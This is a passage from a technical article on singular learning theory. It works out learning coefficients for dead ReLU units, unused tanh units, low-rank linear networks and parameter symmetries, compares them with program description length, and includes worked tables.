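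They also give an example in which a unit goes unused without being dead. The network has seven parameters, with one input, two hidden units and an output that passes through a ReLU. At one setting, the function has two bends, two independent slopes and a height, so five parameters are in use. At another, one hidden unit fires on some inputs, but its outgoing weight and the output bias are both negative, so the output ReLU turns the result into zero. The function then has one bend and one slope, so only two parameters are in use, even though both hidden units fire on some inputs. Similarly, a program can run a calculation and discard the result.

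### A unit at the edge of activity

Without the margin, some of this freedom disappears. An example is a unit a · max(0, x + c) with its incoming weight fixed at 1, inputs uniform between 0 and 1, and a target of zero. When c = −1, the unit is off on every input, but with no margin. Lowering c keeps it off, but raising c by t makes it fire for inputs above 1 − t, and the excess loss is a²t³/6. The bias is therefore free in only one direction, and Aoyagi's rule does not apply because some nearby settings switch the unit on.

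The learning coefficient is nevertheless no higher than for a dead unit. With a = 1 and c ranging from −2 to 0, the values of c with K ≤ ε have total length 1 + (6ε)^(1/3), which is 1.084 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 1.018 at ε = 10⁻⁶. This length tends to 1 as ε shrinks, so the exponent is zero. In general, if dead settings fill a fixed share of every small ball around a setting, λ at that setting cannot exceed the value for the network with the unit deleted.

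Derivatives are less reliable at the edge. If a unit max(0, bx + c) has b = c = 0, then, as Grigsby and colleagues point out, there is no input at which its output is differentiable in both parameters. Yet with inputs between −1 and 1, a quarter of the directions away from that point lead to dead settings. This is a problem for any method that reads λ off the curvature of the loss. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves, for analytic losses, that λ at a minimum is at least half the rank of the matrix of second derivatives. Its experiments on ReLU networks that output zero do not clearly support the inequality, and it leaves the ReLU case open. (The term "node-death" in *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) means something else: a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights have both collapsed.)

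### Units that other inputs would switch on

Whether a unit is dead depends on the inputs as well as the weights. For a single unit max(0, bx + c), Grigsby and colleagues count the parameters that can be detected from its outputs on a given set of inputs. The count is zero if the unit is off at all of those inputs, one if it is on at exactly one, and two if it is on at two or more.

In Aoyagi's example, the second unit would fire wherever x₁ + x₂ is below −1. At the input (−2, −2) it outputs 3, so the network outputs 3 times the unit's outgoing weight. Training on non-negative inputs does not constrain that weight, so the network's output at (−2, −2) is undetermined. If the inputs instead cover the whole plane and the target is the same two-unit formula, both units are live, each on its own region, and each uses three parameters. λ doubles to 3, although the weights and the nominal count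 of eight parameters are unchanged.

If only a small fraction p of the inputs switch the second unit on, λ is still 3, because λ describes the limit of unlimited data. But the unit adds less to the free energy at finite n. Its part of the excess loss is multiplied by p, so its three used parameters add about (3/2) log(np) instead of (3/2) log n. With a million data points and p = 1/1,000, that is 10.4 nats instead of 20.7. When np is well below 1, the data probably contain no input that switches the unit on, so it is effectively dead.

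A ReLU unit that is dead on the given inputs is like a branch of code that those inputs never reach. The unit's incoming weights and bias act as the test for entering the branch, and its outgoing weights are part of what the branch does. Rewriting the contents of the branch doesn't change the program's output on those inputs, so the branch is equivalent to padding when comparing programs that agree on them. Unlike padding, which is never read, the branch may run on other inputs, where rewriting it could change the output. For a fair comparison with 2λ, program length should therefore mean the length of the shortest program that agrees with the function on the given inputs.

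Some dead units are closer to true padding. A unit in the second or a later hidden layer cannot fire on any input if its incoming weights and bias are all negative.

### The free energy of oversized ReLU networks

So far the calculation has concerned one setting of the weights. A Bayesian learner averages over all of them, and the dead settings put a ceiling on its free energy. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, assume that a narrow ReLU network plus Gaussian noise generates the data, and that the learner uses a ReLU network with at least as many layers and at least as many units in each. Any extra layers must be at least as wide as the narrow network's last hidden layer. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, the average free energy is at most

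nS + ½ d\* log n + a constant,

where S is the entropy of the noise and d\* is the nominal parameter count of the narrow network. The size of the learner's own network does not appear in the coefficient of log n.

The proof does not require analyticity. Restricting the integral over parameters to any subset can only raise the free energy, so Nagayasu and Watanabe bound the free energy from above by integrating over a convenient subset. They keep each weight that the narrow network uses within 1/√n of its true value. They give the spare units negative incoming weights and biases, which switch them off, and let their outgoing weights range over a fixed interval. In the extra layers, weights close to the identity matrix and positive biases keep the used units on. These layers therefore act as linear maps, and the final layer undoes their combined effect. On this subset, K is at most a constant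 divided by n. The subset's volume shrinks by a factor of 1/√n for each of the d\* confined weights.

Inputs that are unbounded and can be negative complicate the proof only in the first hidden layer. A spare unit there will fire on some inputs, so its outgoing weights must also be near zero. This adds ½ to the bound for each connection from a spare first-layer unit to a used unit in the next layer.

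The table applies this to a narrow network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output with a bias. The columns for used parameters and λ assume that the inputs are bounded and fall on both sides of the hinge, and that every spare unit is dead.

| Hidden units in the learner | Nominal parameters | Used parameters | λ at this setting | Bound on λ, bounded inputs | Bound on λ, unrestricted inputs |
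|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 401 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 52 |

With bounded inputs, the bound is ½ too high because the proof doesn't use the fact that the live unit can be rescaled. A wide network may also have other settings with a lower λ.

Real data rarely come from a small ReLU network. Nagayasu and Watanabe note that the same bound holds if the divergence between the true distribution and some narrow network shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of data points. A fixed network with a divergence of 10⁻⁶ roughly satisfies this condition at ten thousand data points, where 1/n is 10⁻⁴, but not at ten million, where 1/n is 10⁻⁷.

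Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position of an image. In *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection*, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) find that spare filters in these networks again add nothing to the bound, but that spare convolutional layers increase it, because a later convolution cannot in general undo an earlier one. Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, remove this increase.

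They also ran a small experiment in which n times the test error should approach λ. With four convolutional layers, they measured 15.6 with skip connections and 58.4 without, against theoretical upper bounds of 13 and 51. The value is lower with skip connections, as predicted, and both values are far below 173, half the nominal parameter count. However, both exceed their upper bounds. Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute another anomaly, a three-layer network without skip connections that did better than a two-layer one, to slow convergence of the sampling, which may also explain why the measured values exceed the bounds.

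*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* reported earlier estimates of λ that are also compatible with dead units. For a zero target and ReLU networks with two inputs and three, four or five hidden units, the estimates were 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56. Removing only the rescaling freedom from the nominal counts would have given 5, 6.5 and 8. If the inputs are bounded, all the hidden units can be dead at once, which leaves the output bias as the only used parameter, so λ is at most ½. Dead units cannot explain the similar estimates for networks of SiLU units, a smooth approximation to the ReLU, because a SiLU unit with non-zero incoming weights is never exactly silent over a whole range of inputs.

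## Smooth units with zero outgoing weights

Like SiLU, tanh has no range of inputs over which its output is zero, so a tanh unit is unused only if some weights have exact values. Specifying those values adds to the program length.

Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) study tanh networks with one hidden layer in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*. Following Sussmann (1992), they call a hidden unit redundant if its outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights are all zero, or its incoming weights and bias match another unit's up to a change of sign. They prove that if no unit is redundant, moving in any direction in parameter space changes the function to first order, so no parameter is redundant either. Two such networks compute the same function only if reordering units and flipping signs turns one into the other. These symmetries create several copies of a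 good region but don't change its exponent.

A used tanh unit with N incoming weights, M outgoing weights and no bias therefore adds (N + M)/2 to λ. This is ½ more than a live ReLU unit of the same size adds, because only the ReLU unit can be rescaled. Weight settings with a redundant unit have zero volume, so a network with random weights almost never contains one. An unused tanh unit affects λ only through nearby weight settings.

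### One unused unit

Let the unit contribute a σ(b·x) to the output, where b holds its N incoming weights and a holds its M outgoing weights. We assume that σ(0) = 0, that σ′(0) ≠ 0, and that the target function doesn't need the unit.

Suppose first that a = 0 and b is not zero. Changing b has no effect on the output, so N parameters are free. Changing a adds the term a σ(b·x) to the output, and the excess loss K grows as |a|², so the unit adds M/2 to λ.

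If b = 0 and a is not zero, the incoming and outgoing weights swap roles. Near b = 0 the unit outputs about σ′(0) b·x, so K grows as |b|² if the inputs vary in all N directions. The M outgoing weights are free, and the unit adds N/2.

Near the point where a and b are both zero, K is s²t² up to bounded factors, where s and t are the lengths of a and b. The volume element has a factor s^(M−1) t^(N−1). Watanabe's rule then gives two candidates for λ, M/2 and N/2. The smaller one is λ, and the multiplicity m is 2 if they are equal. With one input and one output, this is the cross from the small cases. *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection* (Aoyagi, 2019) gives the same value, min(M, N)/2, for a tanh unit.

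The table takes ten inputs and three outputs.

| State of the unit | Nominal parameters | Used parameters (rank of second derivatives) | Added to λ | Added to 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 13 | 13 | 13/2 | 13 |
| Incoming weights zero | 13 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Outgoing weights zero | 13 | 3 | 3/2 | 3 |
| Both zero | 13 | 0 | 3/2 | 3 |

In the bottom row, the rank is 0 and 2λ is 3, so the inequality in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* is strict. In the other rows, the rank equals 2λ.

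Adding biases doesn't change these results, as long as the output has one too. When the outgoing weights are zero, the hidden bias can take any value. When the incoming weights are zero, the unit outputs a constant, which the output bias can cancel, so the hidden bias and the outgoing weights can both take any value. Without an output bias, a unit with zero incoming weights and a non-zero bias shifts the output, so it is in use.

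At a = 0, the incoming weights are like padding, since nothing depends on their values, but each outgoing weight has to stay within about 1/√n of zero, where n is the number of data points. This is like a program that runs an irrelevant routine and multiplies the result by a stored number, which must be zero to more digits as the data accumulate. An outgoing weight therefore takes as many bits to specify as any other used parameter, and the number of bits grows with n, unlike the number needed to keep a ReLU unit off.

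### Many units with different incoming weights

Suppose J unused tanh units all have zero outgoing weights, and their incoming weights are non-zero and differ by more than a sign. Bioli and colleagues prove that tanh functions with such weights are linearly independent on any open set of inputs, and that they remain so alongside their derivatives and any polynomials. The J units' contributions therefore cancel only if every outgoing weight is zero. This makes K a positive definite quadratic form in the JM outgoing weights, so the units add JM/2. With one input and one output, 100 units add 50.

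The units cannot cancel against the used part of the network either, so their contribution to the total adds to that of the used units. This requires the inputs to fill some region. If the inputs take only three non-zero values with different magnitudes, the excess loss depends on three output errors, and the 100 units add 3/2 at this setting.

Linear independence is also a weak condition in practice. A hundred tanh curves with weights of ordinary size are very nearly dependent on a bounded interval, so many changes to the outgoing weights barely affect the output. The figure of 50 is correct as the tolerance goes to zero, but the tolerance must be extremely small before changes in all 100 directions affect the output by more than the tolerance.

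### Why small incoming weights lower the cost

The units cost less in total when their incoming weights are small as well. Two units with one input and one output are enough to see why. Expanding tanh in powers of x, their joint output is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) x − ⅓ (a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³) x³ + …

K stays below ε only if every coefficient is smaller than about √ε. If b₁ and b₂ are different and of ordinary size, both outgoing weights must then be within about √ε of zero. The good volume is therefore proportional to ε, which gives λ = 1.

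Suppose instead that b₁ and b₂ are both of size ε^(1/6). Only a share ε^(1/3) of the settings have incoming weights that small. The cubic coefficient is then of order √ε whatever the outgoing weights are, so it adds no condition. The linear coefficient is small enough only if a particular combination of a₁ and a₂ is within √ε/ε^(1/6) = ε^(1/3) of zero. The volume of these settings is therefore proportional to ε^(1/3) × ε^(1/3) = ε^(2/3), which shrinks more slowly than ε. This shows that λ is at most 2/3, and it is in fact equal to 2/3.

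Shrinking the incoming weights loses some volume but removes some conditions, so the best weight size balances these two effects. With more units, there are more conditions to remove.

### Kurumadani's counting rule

Kurumadani gives an upper bound for the result of this balance and explains it as shopping. At the setting where every weight of the unused units is zero, their share of 2λ is at most the number of items that a customer can buy under these rules:

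- The budget is the number of incoming weights, NJ.
- The customer wants at most as many items as there are outgoing weights, MJ.
- The prices are the orders of the non-zero derivatives of the activation function at zero.
- The customer buys the cheapest items first and can buy a fraction of one.

With one input and one output, there is one item of each size. For tanh, only the odd derivatives at zero are non-zero, so the sizes are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Two units allow a total size of 2, which is enough for the first item and a third of the second. Then 2λ = 4/3 and λ = 2/3, as before. With 100 units, the total is enough for exactly ten items, because the first ten odd numbers add up to 100.

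The next table assumes that the target function is zero, so that every hidden unit is unused.

| Unused tanh units | Nominal parameters | Items bought (2λ) | λ, all weights zero | m | λ, outgoing weights zero and incoming weights distinct | Half the nominal count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 18 | 3 | 3/2 | 2 | 9/2 | 9 |
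| 100 | 200 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

The first k odd numbers add up to k², so λ is ½√J whenever J is a perfect square. The network in the bottom row of the table has 200 parameters, but its effective parameter count is only 10. At a million data points, its λ log n is 69 natural units, compared with 691 if the incoming weights are distinct and 1,382 if every parameter counts.

λ takes this value at the point where all weights are zero, but most of the good settings near that point are less extreme. For 100 units, balancing the volume against the conditions gives incoming weights of roughly ε^(1/40), which is about 0.7 at a tolerance of one in a million.

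### The activation function

The function e^x − 1 has non-zero derivatives of every order at zero, so the orders to add up are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. For a hundred unused units, the first thirteen orders add up to 91, and the remaining 9 is 9/14 of the next order. Half of 13 + 9/14 gives λ = 6.8 instead of 5, although the network has the same shape and the target is still zero. For swish (another name for SiLU), the orders are 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and the rule gives a λ of at most 5.2.

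λ can be even lower if the activation function has zero slope at the origin. For example, the lowest-order term in the Taylor series of cos x − 1 has degree 2, so a single unit has λ = 1/4, half the value it would have if that term were linear.

The learning coefficient depends on which derivatives of the activation function are non-zero, but not on how large they are. Adding a thousandth of e^x − 1 to tanh barely changes the function, yet it makes every derivative non-zero and raises the coefficient for 100 units from 5 to 6.8. The new even-order terms are a thousand times smaller than the others, so they contribute about a millionth as much to K and would be detectable only at tolerances well below a millionth. The learning coefficient can therefore change abruptly between networks that no realistic amount of data would distinguish.

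### More inputs and outputs

With M outputs, there are M items of each size, because each output has its own coefficient to keep small. A hundred tanh units with one input and ten outputs still have a capacity of 100. This holds ten items of size 1, ten of size 3, ten of size 5 and 10/7 of an item of size 7. λ is half the number of items, or 15.7. If the incoming weights were distinct, λ would be 500.

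Extra inputs raise the budget, but they also add many more low-degree terms. One input has a single cubic term, two inputs have four (x₁³, x₁²x₂, x₁x₂² and x₂³), and five inputs have 35. For 100 unused tanh units and one output, the bound therefore changes quickly as inputs are added.

| Inputs | Budget | Bound on λ, all weights zero | λ, incoming weights distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 50 |
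| 2 | 200 | 15.5 | 50 |
| 3 | 300 | 28.6 | 50 |
| 4 | 400 | 44 | 50 |
| 5 | 500 | 50 | 50 |

With five inputs, the budget covers all 100 items that the customer wants, and the bound is no lower than for units with distinct incoming weights. This bound shows the reduction from 50 to 5 only for networks with very few inputs. For networks with more inputs, counting one outgoing weight per unit is a better guide to how much the unused units add, until their number becomes enormous.

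### When the bound is exact

For networks with one input, Kurumadani compares the bound with Aoyagi's earlier exact values and finds that they agree if the powers of x in the activation function's Taylor series rise in equal steps. This is true of tanh and e^x − 1, so the figures of 5 and 6.8 are exact. The powers for swish start 1, 2, 4, which are not equally spaced, so 5.2 is only an upper bound.

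With two or more inputs, the true value can be lower than the shopping rule's bound. Aoyagi gives exact values for up to four unused units with any numbers of inputs and outputs. For two tanh units with two inputs and two outputs, the exact coefficient is 5/3, while the shopping rule gives a bound of 2 (a budget of 4 and four items at price 1).

The difference comes from settings where the two units' incoming weight vectors are nearly parallel. When the incoming vectors are in general position, the linear parts of the two units cancel only if all four outgoing weights are close to zero. When they are nearly parallel, the linear parts almost cancel if one weighted sum of the two outgoing vectors is small, which imposes two conditions instead of four. If the incoming vectors are also short, of size about ε^(1/6), the cubic terms are small too. The volume of these settings shrinks as ε^(5/3),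 more slowly than the ε² used to derive the bound. Kurumadani's proof works near incoming weights in general position and leaves out such regions, so it gives an upper bound. A linear activation function can also make the bound strict.

The proof also applies when the network has used units. Each of these adds (N + M)/2, and the customer's purchases are added to that. Here too, the used units' functions must be linearly independent of the terms that the unused units produce. This holds if the inputs have positive density around the origin and the used units' incoming weights are non-zero and differ from each other by more than a sign.

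### Units that share their incoming weights

Unused units can also share the same non-zero incoming weight. For 100 such tanh units with one input, one output and zero outgoing weights, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 7.3 if no used unit has that incoming weight. By comparison, λ is 5 if all the weights are zero and 50 if the incoming weights are distinct.

The value 7.3 has two parts. The sum of the 100 outgoing weights has to be near zero, which contributes ½. The incoming weights can all shift together without adding to the total, so only the 99 differences between them count towards the second part. Away from zero, terms of every order appear, so the 99 is divided into steps of size 1, 2, 3 and so on. This gives 13 full steps and 8/14 of the next, or about 13.6. Half of 13.6, plus ½, is 7.3.

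### Copies of a used unit

A spare unit can instead copy the incoming weight of a used one. Suppose that the target is a tanh(bx), with a and b non-zero, and that the network has two tanh units, both with incoming weight b. The output is correct whenever a₁ + a₂ = a, so the units can split the work in any proportion. Moving the incoming weights to b + β₁ and b + β₂ changes the output by

(a₁ + a₂ − a) tanh(bx) + (a₁β₁ + a₂β₂) x tanh′(bx) + ½ (a₁β₁² + a₂β₂²) x² tanh″(bx) + …

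The first two coefficients behave like the outgoing and incoming weights of a single used unit, and together they contribute 1 to λ. The split between a₁ and a₂ can vary freely. In the one remaining direction, the incoming weights move apart while a₁β₁ + a₂β₂ stays at zero. The output then changes only through the third coefficient, which is quadratic in the separation, so K grows as the fourth power of the separation.

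In *Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) calls such a direction dead and states that a single direction along which K vanishes to order 2k contributes 1/(2k). Here k = 2, so the copy adds 1/4. The network has four nominal parameters but an effective parameter count of 2½, because two parameters are used, one is free and counts as zero, and one counts as a half.

An ordinary unused tanh unit would have added ½. The copy adds less because the used unit can already make the same first-order change by adjusting its own incoming weight, so the copy contributes no new first-order term. For copies in a network with one input and one output, the new terms have orders 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. These orders start higher than those for tanh units at zero but rise more slowly, so copying adds less only when there are few unused units.

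| Spare tanh units | Added to λ, all spare weights zero | Added to λ, copies of a used unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 6.36 |

The two options tie at nine spare units, and beyond that, putting the weights at zero gives the lower total. For swish, Kurumadani's bounds give a tie at 17. For e^x − 1, where the total at zero grows as slowly as the total for copies, copying always gives the lower total. Mixing the two arrangements doesn't help, because each further unit in a group adds no more than the one before, so the total is lowest when all the spare units are in the same place.

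These figures are for one input, the only case in which Kurumadani treats copies. With two or more outputs, the used unit's incoming weight can absorb a first-order change in only one output direction. Some items that count as 1 therefore remain, and a single copy adds ½, the same as a unit at zero.

Kurumadani studies a network of four tanh units learning tanh(x). It has eight parameters, so λ would be 4 if all of them counted, and a network with a single unit would have λ = 1. With three spare units, λ is 5/2 if their outgoing weights are zero and their incoming weights are distinct, 11/6 if all their weights are zero, and 5/3 if they copy the used unit. The network computes the same function in all three cases, but at a million data points the spare units add 20.7, 11.5 and 9.2 nats respectively to the leading term of the free energy.

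Unused smooth units add a little to the description length, whereas padding a program would add nothing. The amount depends on how many units there are, where their weights lie and which activation function they use. As the number of units grows, each one adds less, but the total still rises. With one input and one output, going from 100 unused tanh units to 200 raises λ from 5 to about 7.1, which adds another 41 bits at a million data points.

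## Low-rank matrices, extra layers and symmetries

Extra tanh units keep raising λ because each one can compute a new function. A linear network, whose activation function is σ(x) = x, only multiplies its input by a matrix, so extra units eventually add no new functions. Its redundancy lies in how it stores that matrix. A matrix with M rows and N columns has MN entries, so λ is at most MN/2, however many units the network has.

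### Counting the parameters of a low-rank matrix

The rank r of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. In a 4 × 4 matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of the same row, so one column of four numbers and one row of four numbers determine all sixteen entries. In general, an M × N matrix of rank r is the product of an M × r matrix A and an r × N matrix B, which together contain r(M + N) numbers.

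Some of these numbers are redundant. For any invertible r × r matrix P, the factors AP and P⁻¹B have the same product as A and B. Each P gives a different pair of factors, and P has r² entries, so the matrix itself has

r(M + N) − r² = r(M + N − r)

independent parameters. A 4 × 4 matrix of rank 1 has 7, and one of rank 4 has 16, one for each entry.

A linear network with N inputs, r hidden units and M outputs stores a matrix in this form. Take r = 1, with incoming weights b and outgoing weights a, so the matrix is the column a times the row b. Changing a by α and b by β changes the matrix, to first order, by αb + aβ. This is zero only if α = ta and β = −tb for some number t, meaning that one set of weights grows while the other shrinks to compensate. With four inputs and four outputs there are eight weights, so seven independent directions change the matrix to first order. The eighth follows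 a curve along which the matrix stays the same. If the inputs vary in every direction, the excess loss K grows as the square of the change in the matrix, so λ = 7/2 and m = 1.

The same argument gives λ = r(M + N − r)/2 for any rank r, as long as the hidden width is exactly r. Aoyagi shows that deeper linear networks also have this value if at least one of their layers has width r. In these networks, 2λ equals the number of free parameters in the rank-r matrix.

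### A hidden layer wider than the rank

Statisticians call the two-layer linear network reduced-rank regression. Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, found λ for every combination of N, H, M and r, where H is the hidden width and r is the rank of the target matrix. The method in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) reproduces their values for particular widths.

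The result is easiest to state in terms of the spare widths u = M − r, v = N − r and h = H − r. λ is r(M + N − r)/2 plus an extra amount for the spare part of the network:

- If none of u, v and h exceeds the sum of the other two, the extra amount is (2uv + 2uh + 2vh − u² − v² − h²)/8, with another 1/8 if u + v + h is odd.
- If one of them does exceed that sum, the extra amount is half the product of the other two.

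The table applies this to four inputs, four outputs and a target of rank 1.

| Hidden units | Nominal parameters | Used parameters | λ | 2λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 24 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 32 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| 5 | 40 | 7 | 7.5 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | 48 | 7 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 100 | 800 | 7 | 8 | 16 | 1 |

The first spare unit adds 1.5 to λ, later ones add less, and the sixth and beyond add nothing. To derive these numbers, we can choose coordinates in which the target matrix's only non-zero entry is in the top left corner. The seven used parameters fix the first row and the first column. The spare units then have to leave the remaining 3 × 3 block at zero.

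Counting only weights from the spare inputs and to the spare outputs, a spare unit adds nothing to the product of the incoming and outgoing weight matrices if its three incoming weights are zero or its three outgoing weights are zero. If p spare units have zero incoming weights and q others have zero outgoing weights, there are 3(p + q) conditions, but nonzero contributions from two units can cancel. When the incoming weights of a unit in the first group become t times those of a unit in the second, and the second unit's outgoing weights become −t times those of the first, the product is still zero. Each such pair removes one condition, leaving 3(p + q) − pq.

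With three spare units, the best split is one and two, in either order. This leaves 9 − 2 = 7 conditions, and adding the seven used parameters gives 2λ = 14. With six spare units, a split of three and three leaves 18 − 9 = 9 conditions. The block has only nine entries, so no number of units can impose more than nine conditions. In the table, m is 2 whenever two splits tie for the fewest conditions.

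In general, half the number of conditions at a smooth part of the solution set is only an upper bound on λ. For tanh units, the value at the point where all weights are zero was far lower. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) show in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* that λ in linear networks is exactly half the smallest number of conditions, and therefore call these networks "mildly singular".

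The same count applies when the target is the zero matrix, which needs no parameters. If all three widths are d, every hidden unit is spare, and an even split leaves d² − d²/4 conditions. So λ = 3d²/8 when d is even, and (3d² + 1)/8 when d is odd. For d = 4, λ is 6 and the effective parameter count is 12, although the rank count is zero. Kurumadani's shopping rule gives a bound of d²/2, which is 8 for d = 4, so it is not tight here.

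### More layers

Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks extends the result to any number of layers. Let the network multiply D weight matrices, so that it has D + 1 layer widths, including the N inputs and the M outputs. Subtract the rank r from each width to get the spare widths, and put these in increasing order. The formula needs three more numbers:

- k is the largest number for which the k + 1 smallest spare widths add up to at least k times the largest of those k + 1.
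- s is the sum of those k + 1 spare widths.
- a is the remainder when s is divided by k, or k itself if the division is exact.

If Q is the sum of the squares of the same k + 1 spare widths, then

λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + [s² + a(k − a)]/(4k) − Q/4,

m = a(k − a) + 1.

The first term is half the number of parameters in the target matrix, and the other terms come from the spare widths. Layers outside the k + 1 narrowest don't affect those other terms, however wide they are.

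Suppose that all widths are 4 and the target has rank 1, so every spare width is 3. With two matrices, k = 2, s = 9, a = 1 and Q = 27. The spare part contributes 82/8 − 27/4 = 3.5 and the used part contributes 3.5, so λ = 7. With three matrices, k = 3, s = 12, a = 3 and Q = 36. The used part still contributes 3.5, but the spare part contributes 144/12 − 36/4 = 3, so λ falls to 6.5. A single matrix has λ = 8, because all 16 entries matter even when the target has rank 1.

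The next table gives λ for targets of every rank, still with all widths equal to 4 and no biases.

| Rank of target | Used parameters | λ, one matrix (16 weights) | λ, two (32 weights) | λ, three (48 weights) | λ, four or more (64 weights or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

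Each added layer brings 16 parameters and either lowers λ or leaves it unchanged. When the new matrix is close to the identity, multiplying it into the next matrix gives back the old network, with 16 free parameters left over. Near these settings, the local learning coefficient equals the old λ, so the global λ can't be higher.

It falls when the layers can share the work of blocking the spare directions. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi turn the calculation into a problem of sharing out whole numbers. If all the spare widths equal Δ, the layers must between them block Δ directions. When layer i blocks eᵢ of them, the number of conditions is

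½(Δ² + e₁² + e₂² + … + e_D²).

For a target of rank 1, Δ = 3. A single matrix must block all three directions, which takes (9 + 9)/2 = 9 conditions. With two layers, one can block two directions and the other can block one, which takes 7 conditions. With three layers, each can block one direction, which takes 6. Three layers already block all three directions, so adding a fourth leaves λ at 6.5.

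The order of the widths doesn't affect the spare part, which surprised Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi. For example, a network with widths 2, 2 and 3 has 10 weights and one with widths 2, 3 and 2 has 12, but λ is 2 for both when the target is zero. Aoyagi shows that biases add M/2 to λ however many layers have them, because the hidden biases only shift the output, and the output biases can do that alone.

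Adding layers can also lower λ in non-linear networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) finds this by computing exact values of λ for polynomial networks that have only two parameters and repeat them across layers.

For large matrices, making the network wider or deeper does not bring λ near the rank count. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10 has 19,900 independent parameters, and a network with ten hidden units has λ equal to half that number, 9,950. If the hidden layer has 1,000 units instead, λ is about 377,000. Adding more layers of that width reduces λ, but never below about 255,000.

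Unlike padding, which can't shorten a program or change any function's share of programs, an extra layer increases the share of low-rank matrices, because a product of several matrices is close to low rank if any one of them is. Adding a layer is more like switching to a machine on which low-rank matrices have shorter programs, but switching machines saves at most a constant number of bits, whereas the saving from an extra layer grows with the number of data points n. For the target of rank 1, going from one matrix to two lowers the leading terms of the free energy by log n + log log n, which is 16.4 natural units at a million data points.

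Beyond three layers, λ stays at 6.5 for this target, but the multiplicity m keeps rising, from 1 with three layers to 4 with four, 7 with five and 52 with twenty. At a million data points, λ log n − (m − 1) log log n for the twenty-layer network is 89.8 − 133.9, or about −44. The average penalty can't be negative, because no code is shorter on average than the one based on the true distribution. The bounded remainder in the free-energy formula must therefore be at least 44 on average, so the leading terms are of little use for estimating the penalty for such a deep network at that sample size.

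### Trading one weight against another

The linear network with one hidden unit has eight weights but only seven used parameters. If all the weights are non-zero, changing any one alone changes the matrix, so no weight is idle. The redundancy is a symmetry, which is a change to several parameters at once that leaves the function the same.

Flipping a padding bit has no effect, even if nothing else changes. A symmetry is more like the choice of a variable name in a program. Renaming the variable in one place breaks the program, but renaming it everywhere gives an equivalent program. These equivalent programs also add to a function's share of all programs. Eight 12-bit programs that differ only in their variable names have the same total share as one 9-bit program, so by Levin's coding theorem the function has a program of nine bits, up to a constant.

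A symmetry affects λ in the same way as padding, as a change of coordinates shows. If the top r rows of A form an invertible matrix P, we can write A as A′P, where the top r rows of A′ are the identity matrix. If we also define B′ as PB, then AB = A′B′, and P no longer appears in the product. Its r² entries are free parameters, and the other r(M + N − r) coordinates determine AB. A smooth change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, so each independent direction of symmetry lowers λ by ½, just as a free parameter does.

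Functions can still differ in how many weight settings compute them, which affects the constant in the volume law. In the two-weight network that computes w₁w₂x, let the target be cx with 0 < c < 1, so K = (w₁w₂ − c)². For small ε, the area where K ≤ ε is about 4√ε log(1/c), which is 2.8√ε for c = ½ and 18.4√ε for c = 0.01. Smaller targets have longer solution curves. As c goes to zero, the factor log(1/c) grows without limit, and at c = 0 it is replaced by the extra log(1/ε) factor in the volume.

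Reordering tanh units or flipping their signs also affects only the constant, because it produces separate copies of a solution instead of a continuous family. With 100 used units there are 100! × 2¹⁰⁰ copies, which save up to about 625 bits at any n.

*From Global to Local* (2025) separates global symmetries, which hold at every parameter setting, from local degeneracies, which appear only at some. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two linear layers never changes the network's function. Neither does scaling a ReLU unit by a positive factor and undoing the scaling in the next layer. Dead units and low-rank layers are local cases, as is a layer of ReLU units that all fire on every input. Such a layer acts as a linear layer and gains all the linear symmetries as long as its units stay on.

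The distinction explains the figures for width 4. Each added layer brings 16 parameters, but it also adds an invertible 4 × 4 matrix, with 16 entries, to the symmetry group. Subtracting the dimension of the symmetry group from the nominal parameter count therefore leaves 16 at every depth, and half of that is 8. The values of 7 and 6.5 for the target of rank 1 are lower because the best settings have layers that are not invertible. *From Global to Local* gives the most extreme of these settings for networks of equal width, in which every layer and every product of consecutive layers has the same rank as the target.

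Lau and colleagues can also check numerical estimates of λ against these exact values. But *From Global to Local* warns that linear networks do not show all the degeneracy that other networks can have.

### Symmetry in polynomial networks

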